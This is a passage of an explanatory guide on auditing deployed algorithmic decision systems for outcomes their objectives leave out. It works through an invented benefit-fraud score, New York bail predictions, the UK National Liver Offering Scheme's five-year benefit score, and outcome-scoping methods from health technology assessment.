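# Auditing deployed decision systems against outcomes their designers chose not to measure

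## Why a system can meet its objective and still fail

Governments, hospitals, banks and employers use algorithms to help make decisions about people, such as which patients get extra care, which defendants wait at home for trial and which benefit claims to investigate. Most of these algorithms make predictions, and organisations tend to judge them by how often the predictions come true or whether an official figure improves after launch. Auditing against unmeasured outcomes means checking a system already in use for effects on people that neither measure captures.

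*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys automated decisions in justice, health, education and social services, and describes systems that predict accurately on their training data yet fail to improve the lives of the people they score. One example is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, a tool for identifying students at risk of leaving school. An observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on how students fared.

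### The basic terms

A decision system is an algorithm together with the rule, staff and procedures that turn its output into decisions about people. The definition is broad because a reviewer who looks only at the algorithm will miss harm that comes from the rule attached to it.

The construct is what the organisation cares about, such as medical need or the risk that a released defendant will offend again. Constructs often go unrecorded, so developers use a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the construct. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists familiar proxies, including re-arrest for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness and supervisors' reviews for job performance. The target is the recorded variable that developers train a model to predict, or that operators tune a system to improve.

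In most systems, the target is a proxy for the quantity of interest. The two often differ systematically, not just by random noise, so a model that predicts the proxy accurately can still be a poor guide to that quantity. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives the example of arrest as a proxy for offending. Another example is a US health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

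An omitted outcome is an effect that matters to someone affected by a system but is absent from both the system's target and its official success measures. An own-objective evaluation judges a system by its target or by a success measure derived from it. Even a careful own-objective evaluation cannot detect an omitted outcome, because the data under review do not include it.

### An invented benefit-fraud score

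In this invented example, a city wants to find overpayments of a welfare benefit. Caseworkers used to choose which claims to investigate by their own judgement. They made 400 investigations a year and found 80 overpayments. The city then introduced a model, trained on past investigations, that scores every claim by how likely an investigation is to find an overpayment, and told staff to investigate the claims with the highest scores. They now make 1,000 investigations a year and find 300 overpayments. The hit rate has risen from 20 to 30 per cent, and officials report a success.

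Suppose also that, in both periods, the city suspended payments during the investigation for one in five of the people it eventually cleared.

| Invented figures, per year | Caseworkers alone | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 400 | 1,000 |
| Overpayments found | 80 | 300 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 30% |
| People cleared | 320 | 700 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 64 | 140 |

Wrongful suspensions have more than doubled, but the hit rate does not show the increase. The number of wrongful suspensions per 100 investigations would hide it too, because that fell from 16 to 14. The model is not obviously to blame either. If the city had used it for only 400 investigations, at the same 30 per cent hit rate, it would have wrongly suspended 56 people, fewer than before. The extra suspensions come from the decision to investigate more claims, which is part of the decision system but not the algorithm.

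Whether finding 220 more overpayments justifies 76 more wrongful suspensions depends largely on what a suspension does to a household, and the invented city has no record of that.

### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

A one-off audit examines a system on a single date against stated criteria. In the invented city, an auditor might confirm that the 30 per cent figure is right, compare error rates across groups of claimants and check that staff follow the written procedure. An impact evaluation estimates what the system changed by comparing its results with what would have happened without it. The table above makes a poor impact evaluation because the city changed both how it chose claims and how many it investigated. Continuous monitoring records the same outcomes at regular intervals, so that managers can see a jump in suspensions without waiting for the next audit.

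Any of these evaluations can test a system only against its own objective. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit that begins after the institution has chosen the objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". The same is true of a flawless randomised trial that measures only the hit rate.

### Why outcomes go unmeasured

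The most common reason an outcome goes unmeasured is probably that the data do not exist, because institutions record what they need for their own administration. Liu and colleagues point out that much health data exists to support insurance billing, so a developer who predicts cost is using the data the institution produces. They also distinguish constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that could be measured but have not been, such as detailed health needs. A reviewer should find out early which kind is missing, since an institution can pay to collect data on the second.

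The cost of measuring an outcome also affects whether designers include it in the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a company that recommends content online. The company can measure advertising revenue easily, the quality of users' engagement only at some expense, and the well-being of the community hardly at all. Its designers optimise revenue and engagement quality, and leave well-being out.

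Other outcomes appear too late to be counted, or only in another office's records. In the invented city, a suspended payment might lead to rent arrears within months and an eviction the following year, long after the fraud unit has reported its hit rate. A court or housing department would record the eviction, but the fraud unit has no duty to consult those records. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that a system can cut administrative costs while shifting the burden of delay, documentation and appeal to claimants, and they want auditors to treat that burden as part of the system's performance.

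Officials may also leave out an outcome because they disagree about its value. Liu and colleagues describe research on housing vouchers that found priority rules built from a loose mix of values, including ideas about the deserving poor, local ties and health needs. No single target follows from that mix, so whoever picks one settles the disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

Some organisations also prefer not to know about a harm, because recording it can bring a duty to act, a lawsuit or bad publicity. But the gap in the data looks the same whatever caused it, so a reviewer needs other evidence before calling an omission deliberate. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to establish who selected the objective, which alternatives those people considered and why they thought the proxies represented the underlying goal. They use the term "bias laundering" for turning political choices into technical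 targets and then presenting them to the public with the authority of an audit, and they say explicitly that the term does not imply intentional concealment.

Records of this sort can show whether an omission was a choice or an oversight. Minutes in which officials discuss wrongful suspensions and decide against counting them show a choice, though possibly a defensible one if counting was expensive and someone had obtained a quote. A data field that staff once filled in, and that a manager removed after a bad quarter, also suggests a choice, and one that is harder to defend. Signs of an oversight include design papers that never mention suspensions, a project team with no contact with claimants, and a prompt start to counting once somebody raised the matter. Missing papers prove little either way. An oversight becomes a choice if managers still don't count suspensions after a caseworker has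 told them about the problem. Without such evidence, the reviewer can write that the city did not measure suspensions, but should not speculate about the motive.

### Effort moves to the measured task

Long before public offices used machine learning, economists described one way that leaving an outcome unmeasured can cause harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

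In the model the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance, which equals effort plus random noise. The worker dislikes risk and chooses how much effort to give each task. If the employer can measure only task 1, and the worker does some of both tasks, the best pay rate is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measure. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes more costly to the worker, and C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the more the unmeasured task is worth, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. The reward can even become negative. When the tasks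 help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the reward should be stronger the more the unmeasured task is worth, because rewarding the measured task also encourages effort on the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage is best, even for a worker who does not mind risk, when effort moves freely between the tasks, neglecting the unmeasured task makes the job worthless, and the worker will do a certain amount without any bonus. Under these conditions, any reward for the measured task would lead the worker to put all their effort into it.

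The theory is about how people divide their working time, so it applies to the staff around the algorithm. In the invented city, the caseworker who could lift a suspension early may be the same person who opens the next investigation, and managers count only the investigations that find something. A reviewer can check whether the two tasks draw on the same hours. If a separate team handles suspensions, the mechanism is much weaker. This separation is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, which is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

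### The decision-maker values more than the label

A system can also fall short when nobody shifts their effort. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm could improve on New York City judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Using records on 758,027 defendants, they trained a model to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. They then simulated a policy of releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. In the simulation, failures to appear fell by about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by about 42 per cent with no more failures to appear.

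Those gains could be illusory if judges do better on other outcomes they value, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They checked for it where they had data. With the release rate held constant, ranking defendants by flight risk also cut re-arrests by 11.1 per cent, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. The share of jail inmates from racial and ethnic minorities hardly changed, at 90.1 per cent compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. The omitted payoffs they could check did not overturn the result, which shows that an omission alone does not prove harm.

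Bail was chosen for study because few of the goals that matter to the decision are missing from the data. Sentencing looks similar but is much harder to assess, since deterrence, retribution and remorse all enter the decision and the data contain none of them. Better predictions of reoffending would not show that a judge had passed the wrong sentence.

The argument holds only if the decision-maker has aims beyond the label and the algorithm's choice of people affects those aims. The New York simulation also rested on the assumptions that judges would follow the algorithm and that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved much like similar defendants whom judges did release. Sizeable gains remained even under the most pessimistic version of the second assumption that was tested. The simulation's checks also cover only recorded outcomes. The harm of jail can increase while the number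 of people in jail stays the same if the newly jailed have more to lose, such as a job or the care of a child, and checks on crime and race cannot show whether they do.

Guerdan and colleagues note that researchers use "omitted payoffs bias" in two senses, and the remedies differ. Some mean a problem with the prediction itself, such as a mismeasured label or information the model lacks. Others mean that people care about more than the predicted risk. The invented fraud score has both problems. Its label, "overpayment found", covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. A cleaner label would fix that, but it would not help a cleared claimant who went six weeks without money.

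### Optimising an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens as optimisation continues. In their model, a person values all L attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A machine maximises a fixed objective that covers only some of these attributes.

The first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher. That trade might still be good for the person, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it becomes terrible. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low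 enough. Continued optimisation will then eventually push well-being below any given level. In the content-recommendation example, overall value rises at first, levels off and then drops, whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose to optimise. An early review could therefore find a real benefit but be a poor predictor of results in later years.

This result differs from the familiar tendency of measures to degrade once they become targets, because the proxy here can remain a perfectly accurate record of the attributes it covers. The result assumes that the objective never changes, the optimisation never stops, and the omitted attributes compete with the included ones for resources. These are strong assumptions, and the invented city meets them only in part, since its budget caps investigations at 1,000 a year. The theorem therefore does not show that the fraud score does more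 harm than good, or when any decline would begin. It does suggest checking whether higher scores on the target come from making claimants worse off, how badly off claimants could become, and whether anyone ever revises the target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, though they concede that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, choosing whichever attributes matter most at the time. This works if the machine does not waste resources and the world changes slowly between revisions. But the model assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world before each revision, including the omitted attributes, which a city cannot do if it has never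 counted its wrongful suspensions.

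## Establish what the system optimises and how success was declared: the UK liver offering scheme

A reviewer needs to know what a system optimises before they can say what it leaves out, and the official name of a score is often a poor guide. The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018, offers donated livers to the patients with the highest "transplant benefit", calculated as the extra days a transplant is expected to let them live within the next five years. The five-year limit matters a great deal to younger patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, has published its rules, launch slides and monitoring figures, so an outsider can reconstruct the objective.

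### How to reconstruct an objective

An auditor first collects and dates the rules now in force, the launch presentation, technical papers, committee minutes and monitoring reports. The dates matter because organisations often change a system but leave older descriptions of it in circulation. The auditor then answers six questions.

1. What is the target? Look for the formula or the recorded variable, and ignore the label.
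2. What is the time horizon? A target that counts outcomes over one year can rank people quite differently from one that counts them over twenty. Find out why the designers chose the period.
3. Which population does the system cover? Some people and cases usually fall under other rules. Note also whose records the developers used to train the model.
4. What is the decision rule? Trace each step from the score to the decision, including filters, tie-breaks, staff discretion and appeals.
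5. What are the official success measures? Separate those that the organisation fixed before launch from those it reported afterwards.
6. Who chose all this? Look for the committee, the alternatives it compared, the objections it received and its replies.

The final step is to write the answers as one sentence that a member of the public could follow, ask the people who run the system to correct it, and test it on a few real scores. For the liver scheme, the core of that sentence might be "When no urgent patient takes a liver, offer it to the person whose expected number of days alive in the next five years would rise the most."

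### The target: days alive within five years

On its public web page, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the organisation expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers. Life-years gained are the construct, and the target is narrower. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff from early 2018, defines the transplant benefit score (TBS) as the area between two survival curves over five years:

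TBS = ∫₀ᵀ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, where T = 5 years

S₁(t) is the predicted chance that a patient will be alive at time t if they receive this particular liver, and S₀(t) is the same chance if they stay on the waiting list without a transplant. The area under a survival curve up to a time limit equals the average time a person lives before that limit, so the score is measured in days and cannot exceed about 1,826. One example patient in the slides has a score of 689.73968.

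Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, and the British Liver Trust, a charity, describe the score less exactly, as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years. That would be a different target. If two patients would do equally well with a transplant but would certainly die without one, the first next month and the second in four years, they would get the same score under this description, because neither could live five years untreated. The area-based score puts the first patient almost four years ahead. Checking descriptions against real scores helps, because a score of 689 makes sense only as a number of days.

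In 2024, researchers combined records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh with synthetic data to see how age affects the transplant benefit score. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the UK End-Stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which is based on a few blood tests, with a median of 56 in both groups. But the median transplant benefit score was 1,317 in the older group and 706 in the younger group. Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three-quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095.

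The first three rows of the table below use the study's medians to show where the gap comes from. The differences don't quite match the median scores, because subtracting medians does not give the median difference. The last three rows are invented to show what could happen without the five-year limit.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive within five years, with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
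| Days alive within five years, without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |
| Invented full lifetime, with a transplant | 12 years | 30 years |
| Invented full lifetime, without one | 1 year | 4 years |
| Invented lifetime gain | 11 years | 26 years |

The older patient comes first by 624 days with the limit, but the younger patient would come first by 15 years without it. Removing the limit reverses the order whenever the younger patient's gain after year five exceeds the older patient's by more than 624 days, or about 1.7 years. Many younger patients would probably gain that much more, but someone whose disease was likely to return in the new liver might not.

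The table also shows that the score, which the scheme calls a measure of benefit, mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant. Of the 624 days between the two groups, 598 come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from predicted survival with one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that survival with a transplant makes so little difference because about 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so with the limit in place almost every group gets a prediction of around four and a half years.

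Removing the five-year limit would also cause problems. Statisticians would have to predict survival decades ahead, and the younger patient in the invented example would get the liver even though the older one has much less time to wait for another. People would disagree about whether that is right. The limit favours the older patient without anyone having to argue for that choice.

### Which patients and livers the score covers

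The transplant benefit score ranks only some patients, and only for some livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, offers livers first to people whose liver has suddenly failed, children with a rare liver cancer and people who need several organs. If none of them takes the liver, a computer chooses at random between two lists. Nine times in ten it picks the list of people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the main adult liver cancer, and ranks them by transplant benefit score. Otherwise it picks the list of people with other conditions, known as variant syndromes, and ranks them by waiting time. At launch, it picked the second list only 3 per cent of the time.

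This applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, whose doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the monitoring report of October 2025, counts about 2,400 livers that went to patients through the score-ranked list. UK surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors over the same period, so the score determined the recipient in little more than a third of cases.

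A patient with a low score may still get a liver another way, which matters when measuring the harm to younger patients. In *NLOS* in September 2025, PSC Support called the locally allocated livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile-duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Local doctors had used these livers to make up for long waits under the national score.

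When a liver is allocated by score, the computer removes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, applies the blood-group rules and sorts the remaining patients by score. The liver is offered to the patient at the top, and the hospital can accept it only for that patient. Narayanan and colleagues, citing a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023, report that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal. The policy breaks ties by registration number, but ties are rare because the computer calculates scores to five decimal places. The fifth decimal place of a day is less than one second, and no model can predict survival that precisely.

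The documents give different inputs for the score. The launch slides list 21 patient factors and 7 donor factors, while the 2025 policy lists 16 and 6. One of the 16 is whether the patient is in hospital, but the monitoring report shows that the organisation set its weight to zero in May 2023 for patients without cancer. A reviewer who relied on the list of inputs would think that being in hospital still affected these patients' priority.

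### Who chose the objective and the success measures

NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group began work on a national scheme in 2007. Participants at a 2012 conference favoured ranking patients by benefit but wanted more work on it. In November 2013 the group set up a small unit to compare the options and recommend the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. These became the official success measures. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* confirms that UK policy judges an offering scheme by survival from registration, not from transplant. This is sensible because, if only survival after transplant counted, a scheme could look successful by picking the healthiest patients and leaving the sickest to die on the list.

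The unit compared existing practice with three rules. A need rule offers the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it, a utility rule to the patient who would live longest with it, and a benefit rule to the patient whose life it would extend the most. Statisticians simulated each rule on 629 donors and 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013.

| Rule | Died, or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
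|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule performed best, but it saved no more lives than the need rule and added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4 per cent. The need rule alone would have delivered 89 per cent of the benefit rule's improvement in patient-years over existing practice. Narayanan and colleagues see these results as an early sign that predicted survival after a transplant was adding little to the score.

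The slides presented the simulation as a forecast that the scheme could save 45 more lives a year. But the simulation allocated livers from both kinds of donor, and the scheme that began in 2018 covers only one of them. The benefit rule's total patient-years work out at 4.1 per patient, which is too low for whole lifetimes if 85 per cent of recipients are still alive after five years. Most likely, the simulation, like the score, stopped counting at about five years. If so, the test used to select the benefit rule could not have revealed a loss of later years among the young.

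Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that told officials in 2015 that the five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. The group added that a long wait harms a young person's career and family prospects, which the score also ignores. The developers said they chose five years because they had data for that period but not for a longer one. That was a fair reason when they built the models, which used data from patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. After the 2015 warning, though, nobody could call the omission an oversight. NHS Blood and Transplant kept the limit when it re-estimated the models in October 2022.

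### How the scheme declared success

Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated the scheme's first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). Allen and Taylor work for NHS Blood and Transplant. Compared with the period before the launch, deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), survival after joining the list improved (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The evaluation concludes that the scheme delivered on its objectives.

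That verdict is reasonable on the two measures in the original brief, and fewer deaths on the waiting list are a real achievement. But Allen and colleagues give the scheme's aims as more transparency, longer survival for everyone on the list and fairer access to transplants. Their conclusion rests on the survival results, which cannot show whether access became fairer or whether patients could understand how the scheme ranked them. Narayanan and colleagues also note that Allen and colleagues discuss the five-year limit as a weakness without mentioning that it moves younger patients down the list.

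Longer monitoring makes the success look less certain. NHS Blood and Transplant tracks the share of patients who, within a year of joining the list, die or leave it because they have become too ill. The annual figure was 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since. Within two years of joining, the share was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

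Patients did much better in the scheme's best year than before it began, and slightly worse in its worst year. These figures do not contradict Allen and colleagues, who studied only the first two years, but the early improvement did not hold in every later year. In the simulation, deaths and removals fell by almost half, and a lasting fall of that size would be easy to see in these figures.

A before-and-after comparison can show whether the totals changed, and roughly by how much, but not that the score caused the change. The 2018 reform changed two things at once, as the invented city did. The score replaced ranking by severity, and livers went to patients anywhere in the country instead of being offered first to the local hospital. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing may account for some of the lives saved, because it sent livers to very ill patients in regions that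 had been short of them.

Other events also make the score's effect hard to isolate. Between March and July 2020, because of COVID-19, hospitals could give an offered liver to any suitable patient, and four centres temporarily closed to adult transplants the following winter. Retrieval teams also made more use of a technique that pumps warm, oxygenated blood through the organs of donors whose hearts have stopped. They used it for 8 per cent of these donors in 2019–20 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2025–26, while the share of these donors' livers that reached a patient rose from 17 to 39 per cent (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). More livers should mean fewer deaths on the list under almost any ranking. Isolating the score's effect takes a stronger design, such as a comparison with patients not covered by the change.

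Totals also don't show who gained and who lost. After the scheme began, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list evened out across the age range. This helped older patients and is a serious point in the scheme's favour. But the official figures count a death at 30 the same as a death at 65, and a year of waiting the same whether or not the patient loses their job because of it.

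Younger patients could get a liver offer, but often only when they were much sicker than older patients. In the Edinburgh modelling, many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, before an offer became likely. For some older patients, an offer became likely with a score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further than the evidence in telling the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

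### The dispute over liver cancer

A separate criticism concerns the prediction itself. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter to *The Lancet* by Antony Attia and four colleagues, reported that the model for survival on the waiting list gave odd results for patients with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that if a patient's record was changed only to say that they had cancer, the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant, which lowered their score. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the COVID-19 suspension, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

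The cause is probably how the statisticians built the models. They fitted one to 660 patients with cancer and another to 3,859 without, and the two groups joined the list for different reasons. A patient with fairly good blood tests and no tumour must usually be ill in some other way to be listed, whereas one with the same blood tests and a tumour may be listed only because of the tumour, and may be in less danger over the next few months. So even if each model fits its own group well, comparing them could be misleading.

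Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (*The Lancet*, July 2023). According to a reader's summary posted under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. They also pointed to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. If they are right about these patients, low scores that look like bias may be medically sensible for some of them, since the scores may correctly reflect who can safely wait.

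The defence is plausible for the group it describes, but it does not justify almost never offering livers to cancer patients through the score. Even when a patient's liver is stable, a tumour can grow during the wait until a transplant is no longer worthwhile. NHS Blood and Transplant seems to have accepted that something was wrong, since its 2022 update was meant to correct the problem. In April 2025, patient charities were still asking whether the correction had worked.

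This episode also shows the limits of reconstructing an objective. A reviewer could write down the target, horizon and decision rule perfectly and still miss the cancer problem, because it came from the model's predictions and not from the goal. Narayanan and colleagues point out that reading the model's coefficients could not have revealed it either. Finding it required scoring a population of simulated patients. Reviewers should always try the score on pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. This is quite easy for the liver scheme, since a research team has built a public calculator.

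### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. The British Liver Trust, in *Your voice matters* (2025), invited them to complete a survey that March, and its guide reopened the original choice between need, utility and benefit. Ranking by need is easy to explain and protects the sickest patients, but they may not live as long after a transplant. Ranking by utility gains the most years of life from each liver, but it leaves the sickest waiting, and doctors find long-term survival hard to predict. Ranking by benefit tries to balance need and utility, and the charity calls it the hardest of the three goals to check.

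None of the three rules measures quality of life on the waiting list. In April, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven organisations, asked for it to count in deciding who gets a liver. One patient had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except sleep on the sofa. Another had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Such patients may be in little danger of dying soon, so a score that counts only days alive gives them low priority however much they suffer. The organisations also wanted the review to reconsider the weight given to age, and to consider survival beyond five years now that more data exist.

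The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients and charities at two webinars in September, and PSC Support's written response describes several of them. The committee favoured a score based on need that included quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD. It also recommended that age no longer enter the score as an unadjusted variable, that patients have a way to appeal, and that a public tool let them see how the scheme ranks them. The committee accepted that there was not yet a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, so including it depends on further work.

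Moving from benefit to need would not by itself help younger patients, because almost all of their disadvantage comes from the prediction that they will survive longer without a transplant. A need score built on the same prediction would keep that disadvantage. The recommendation on age therefore matters more to them than the move to need. UKELD does not use age, and its median was the same for the younger and older Edinburgh patients.

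Removing age could increase deaths on the waiting list, though. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood tests, a score that ignores age will miss some of the people in most danger. The two official success measures would then get worse while the scheme became fairer to the young. The people in charge would need to say in advance how many more deaths they would accept, and measure something other than deaths to know what the change had achieved.

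The policy that took effect in October 2025, after the webinars, still ranks patients by the transplant benefit score. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) listed the likely impact of the recommendations as work in progress. Derek Manas, the organisation's medical director, announced in his bulletin for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about cancer, and Mumford heads the organisation's transplant statistics. Doug Thorburn, who led the review, co-wrote the evaluation that declared the scheme a success.

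These documents show a decision to move towards implementation, but not which recommendations the organisation adopted in 2026 or when a new score would start. PSC Support had already complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect. Anyone reviewing the scheme should check the latest allocation policy and the Liver Advisory Group's minutes before assuming the score has changed.

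## List the outcomes that were left out

Once a reviewer knows what a system optimises, they can list the outcomes it ignores, and they should finish the list before they study the results. A reviewer who starts with the data tends to pick outcomes that somebody already records, and one who has seen the results may choose, perhaps unintentionally, outcomes that support the verdict they expect. Health technology assessment, a structured review of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs that helps a health system decide whether to use it, has procedures for avoiding both mistakes.

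### Fixing the question before the evidence arrives

Health assessors write each research question in a standard form called PICO, which names the population, intervention, comparator (what patients would get otherwise) and outcomes. EUnetHTA 21's *D4.2 Scoping Process* (2023), a guideline that European assessment agencies wrote to prepare for EU-wide reviews, says that the scope "should not be data driven". Assessors base the questions on what health systems need to decide, and the questions determine which data the manufacturer must supply.

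EU law has required joint clinical assessments of new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, since 12 January 2025. Selected high-risk medical devices followed from June 2026, and all remaining new medicines must comply by 2030, according to *Countdown to JCA* (Malmenas, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1381* (European Commission, 2024) sets out who decides the scope for medicines. An assessor drafts the PICOs, each member state says what its health system needs, and the assessor merges the requests. Patients and clinical experts comment on the merged version. A subgroup of national representatives then settles the scope and sends it to the company, which normally has 100 days to submit its evidence. The company has no vote on the scope but can ask for a meeting to have it explained.

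The assessor tries to minimize the number of PICOs, mostly by cutting comparators. If one country insists on a comparison with treatment 3 and another would accept treatment 2 or 3, treatment 3 alone satisfies both. Outcomes are harder to cut because EUnetHTA 21 tells assessors to include, in principle, every requested outcome in every PICO, even a harm that concerns only one country.

The assessors may already know roughly how the trials turned out, because the company must hand over the clinical overview from its licence application at the start. The scope is still protected because many countries settle it in a formal step before the full evidence arrives. A reviewer of a deployed algorithm usually knows the headline figures too, because officials have already announced them. The reviewer can still date the outcome list and publish it before requesting anything else.

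In June, the European Commission published the first joint report, *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026), which covers a drug for a childhood brain tumour. According to *Access in all areas?* (2026), a commentary in the *Journal of Comparative Effectiveness Research*, the assessors set eight PICOs, but the company could provide comparative data for only two. The assessors rejected one of those because the only evidence on the rival treatment came from conference abstracts. The remaining comparison included only twelve patients on the new drug and had no data on quality of life or symptoms.

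These gaps appear in the report as unanswered questions. They would have been easy to overlook if the assessors had built their questions around the company's trial, which had no comparison group. Listing an outcome does not produce evidence about it. Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026) reported the publication of a sixth assessment on 1 December 2026, so it is still early to judge whether companies will start collecting the evidence requested in the scopes.

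### Agreeing which outcomes matter

Joint assessments don't rank outcomes, because each country decides price and coverage for itself. Someone reviewing a single system has to do the ranking themselves, and medical researchers have two established methods for it.

A core outcome set is the minimum set of outcomes that every trial in a given disease should measure. Its developers first list candidate outcomes from earlier trials and patient interviews. Patients and professionals then rate each candidate, usually from 1 to 9, in a survey with two or more rounds. Between rounds, participants see how each group rated the candidates and can change their own ratings. A common rule keeps an outcome if at least 70 per cent of each group rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15 per cent rate it 1 to 3. A consensus meeting settles disagreements between the groups.

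The scale comes from GRADE, a system that guideline panels use to judge medical evidence. Outcomes rated 7 to 9 are critical for the decision, those rated 4 to 6 are important but not critical, and those rated 1 to 3 have limited importance. Guyatt and colleagues, in *GRADE*, rank the outcomes of drugs that lower blood phosphate in people with kidney failure. Death comes first, followed by heart attacks and fractures, with pain further down. All of these happen to patients, whereas the phosphate level is only what the drug acts on.

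*GRADE guidelines* asks panels to specify every important outcome, whether or not any study has measured it. Panels rate the importance of outcomes before gathering evidence and again afterwards. According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), a panel makes its final decision about which outcomes are critical at the second rating. The second rating is useful when a review uncovers an unexpected harm, but it also lets a panel downgrade an outcome that turned out badly. A reviewer should keep both sets of ratings and explain every change.

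Rheumatoid arthritis shows why even careful professionals should not compile the list alone. In the early 1990s, specialists agreed on a core set of outcomes for drug trials that included swollen and tender joints, physical function, blood markers of inflammation, and patients' own ratings of pain, but not fatigue. OMERACT, an international group that agrees on what rheumatology trials should measure, invited patients to its 2002 conference, where they told researchers that fatigue was one of the worst parts of the disease. Researchers then examined how common fatigue was and whether questionnaires could measure it reliably. At its 2006 conference, OMERACT recommended measuring fatigue in future trials alongside the core set.

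### Matrices and maps for algorithms

The nearest equivalent in algorithm auditing is a table with a row for each group of people and a column for each concern. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the California State Assembly's website, calls this an Ethical Matrix and tells auditors to identify groups inside and outside the organisation, ask them for concrete legal or ethical concerns, colour the cells by priority, and develop tests and remedies for the worst risks. One example is Meta's settlement with the US government over housing adverts. The concern was that adverts reached people unequally by race and sex, so the test compared the people eligible to see an advert with those who saw it.

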